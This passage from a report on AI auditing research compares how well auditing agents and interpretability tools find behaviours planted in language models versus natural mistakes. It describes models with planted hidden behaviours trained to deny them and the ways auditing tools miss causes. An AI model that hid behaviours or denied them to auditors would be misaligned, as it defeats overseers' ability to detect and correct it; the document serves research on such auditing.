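| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

On the hardest rules, RelP raised the field score by 22.7 points but prediction accuracy by only 3.6. To predict well, an agent also needs the exact cut-off values, and a rule with four fields can have 15 of them. A simple program that copied the model's answer to the most similar example scored 59.0 per cent on these rules without identifying any fields. Someone choosing auditors by prediction score would have learned little about which ones knew what the model was responding to.

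Averaged over all the rules, the two scores agree much more closely. Among the language-model agents, the three best at prediction were also the three best at naming fields, in the same order. The test's design partly explains this agreement, because each agent made its predictions from the rule it had written down. Naming the fields also doesn't show that an agent can spot misbehaviour, since a rule about which car to buy counts as misbehaviour only if someone has said which cars the model should choose.

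Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also tested auditing tools on prediction in *Would this change your answer?*, where they looked for unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. When max is 10 and min is 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, usually 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. Like the programmers who saw misleading variable names, Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested.

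A predictor model read a conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) did not improve its predictions, although researchers had used all three successfully in earlier audits. A tool can therefore help auditors find planted behaviours without helping to predict a model's natural ones. The contrast with AuditBench is weaker, because the activation tools helped only on its easier models.

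### Planted and unplanned misbehaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier for such tools to find because they leave unusual traces. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is often in the prompt, as the parameter names were, so finding it active in the model is not unusual. The auditor has to work out that the names caused the mistake, and the tools' output almost never describes such a connection. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

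Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than some unplanned ones, because researchers often train models to deny the planted behaviours, while a model with an unplanned behaviour may have had no such training. The success rate on planted behaviours could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate on unplanned ones.

A model may also show its planted behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven of them showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Sheshadri and colleagues had used an easier standard, finding that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than Llama without the added training. An auditor who fails to report a behaviour that a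 model hardly shows may not have made a mistake.

Models can also have faults that the researchers did not plant. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 of their agents' transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the model being audited had sometimes continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these models were KTO-trained. An error in the training data caused this, and the researchers corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported the invented replies would have found a real fault, but the scoring would have counted its report as a wrong guess.
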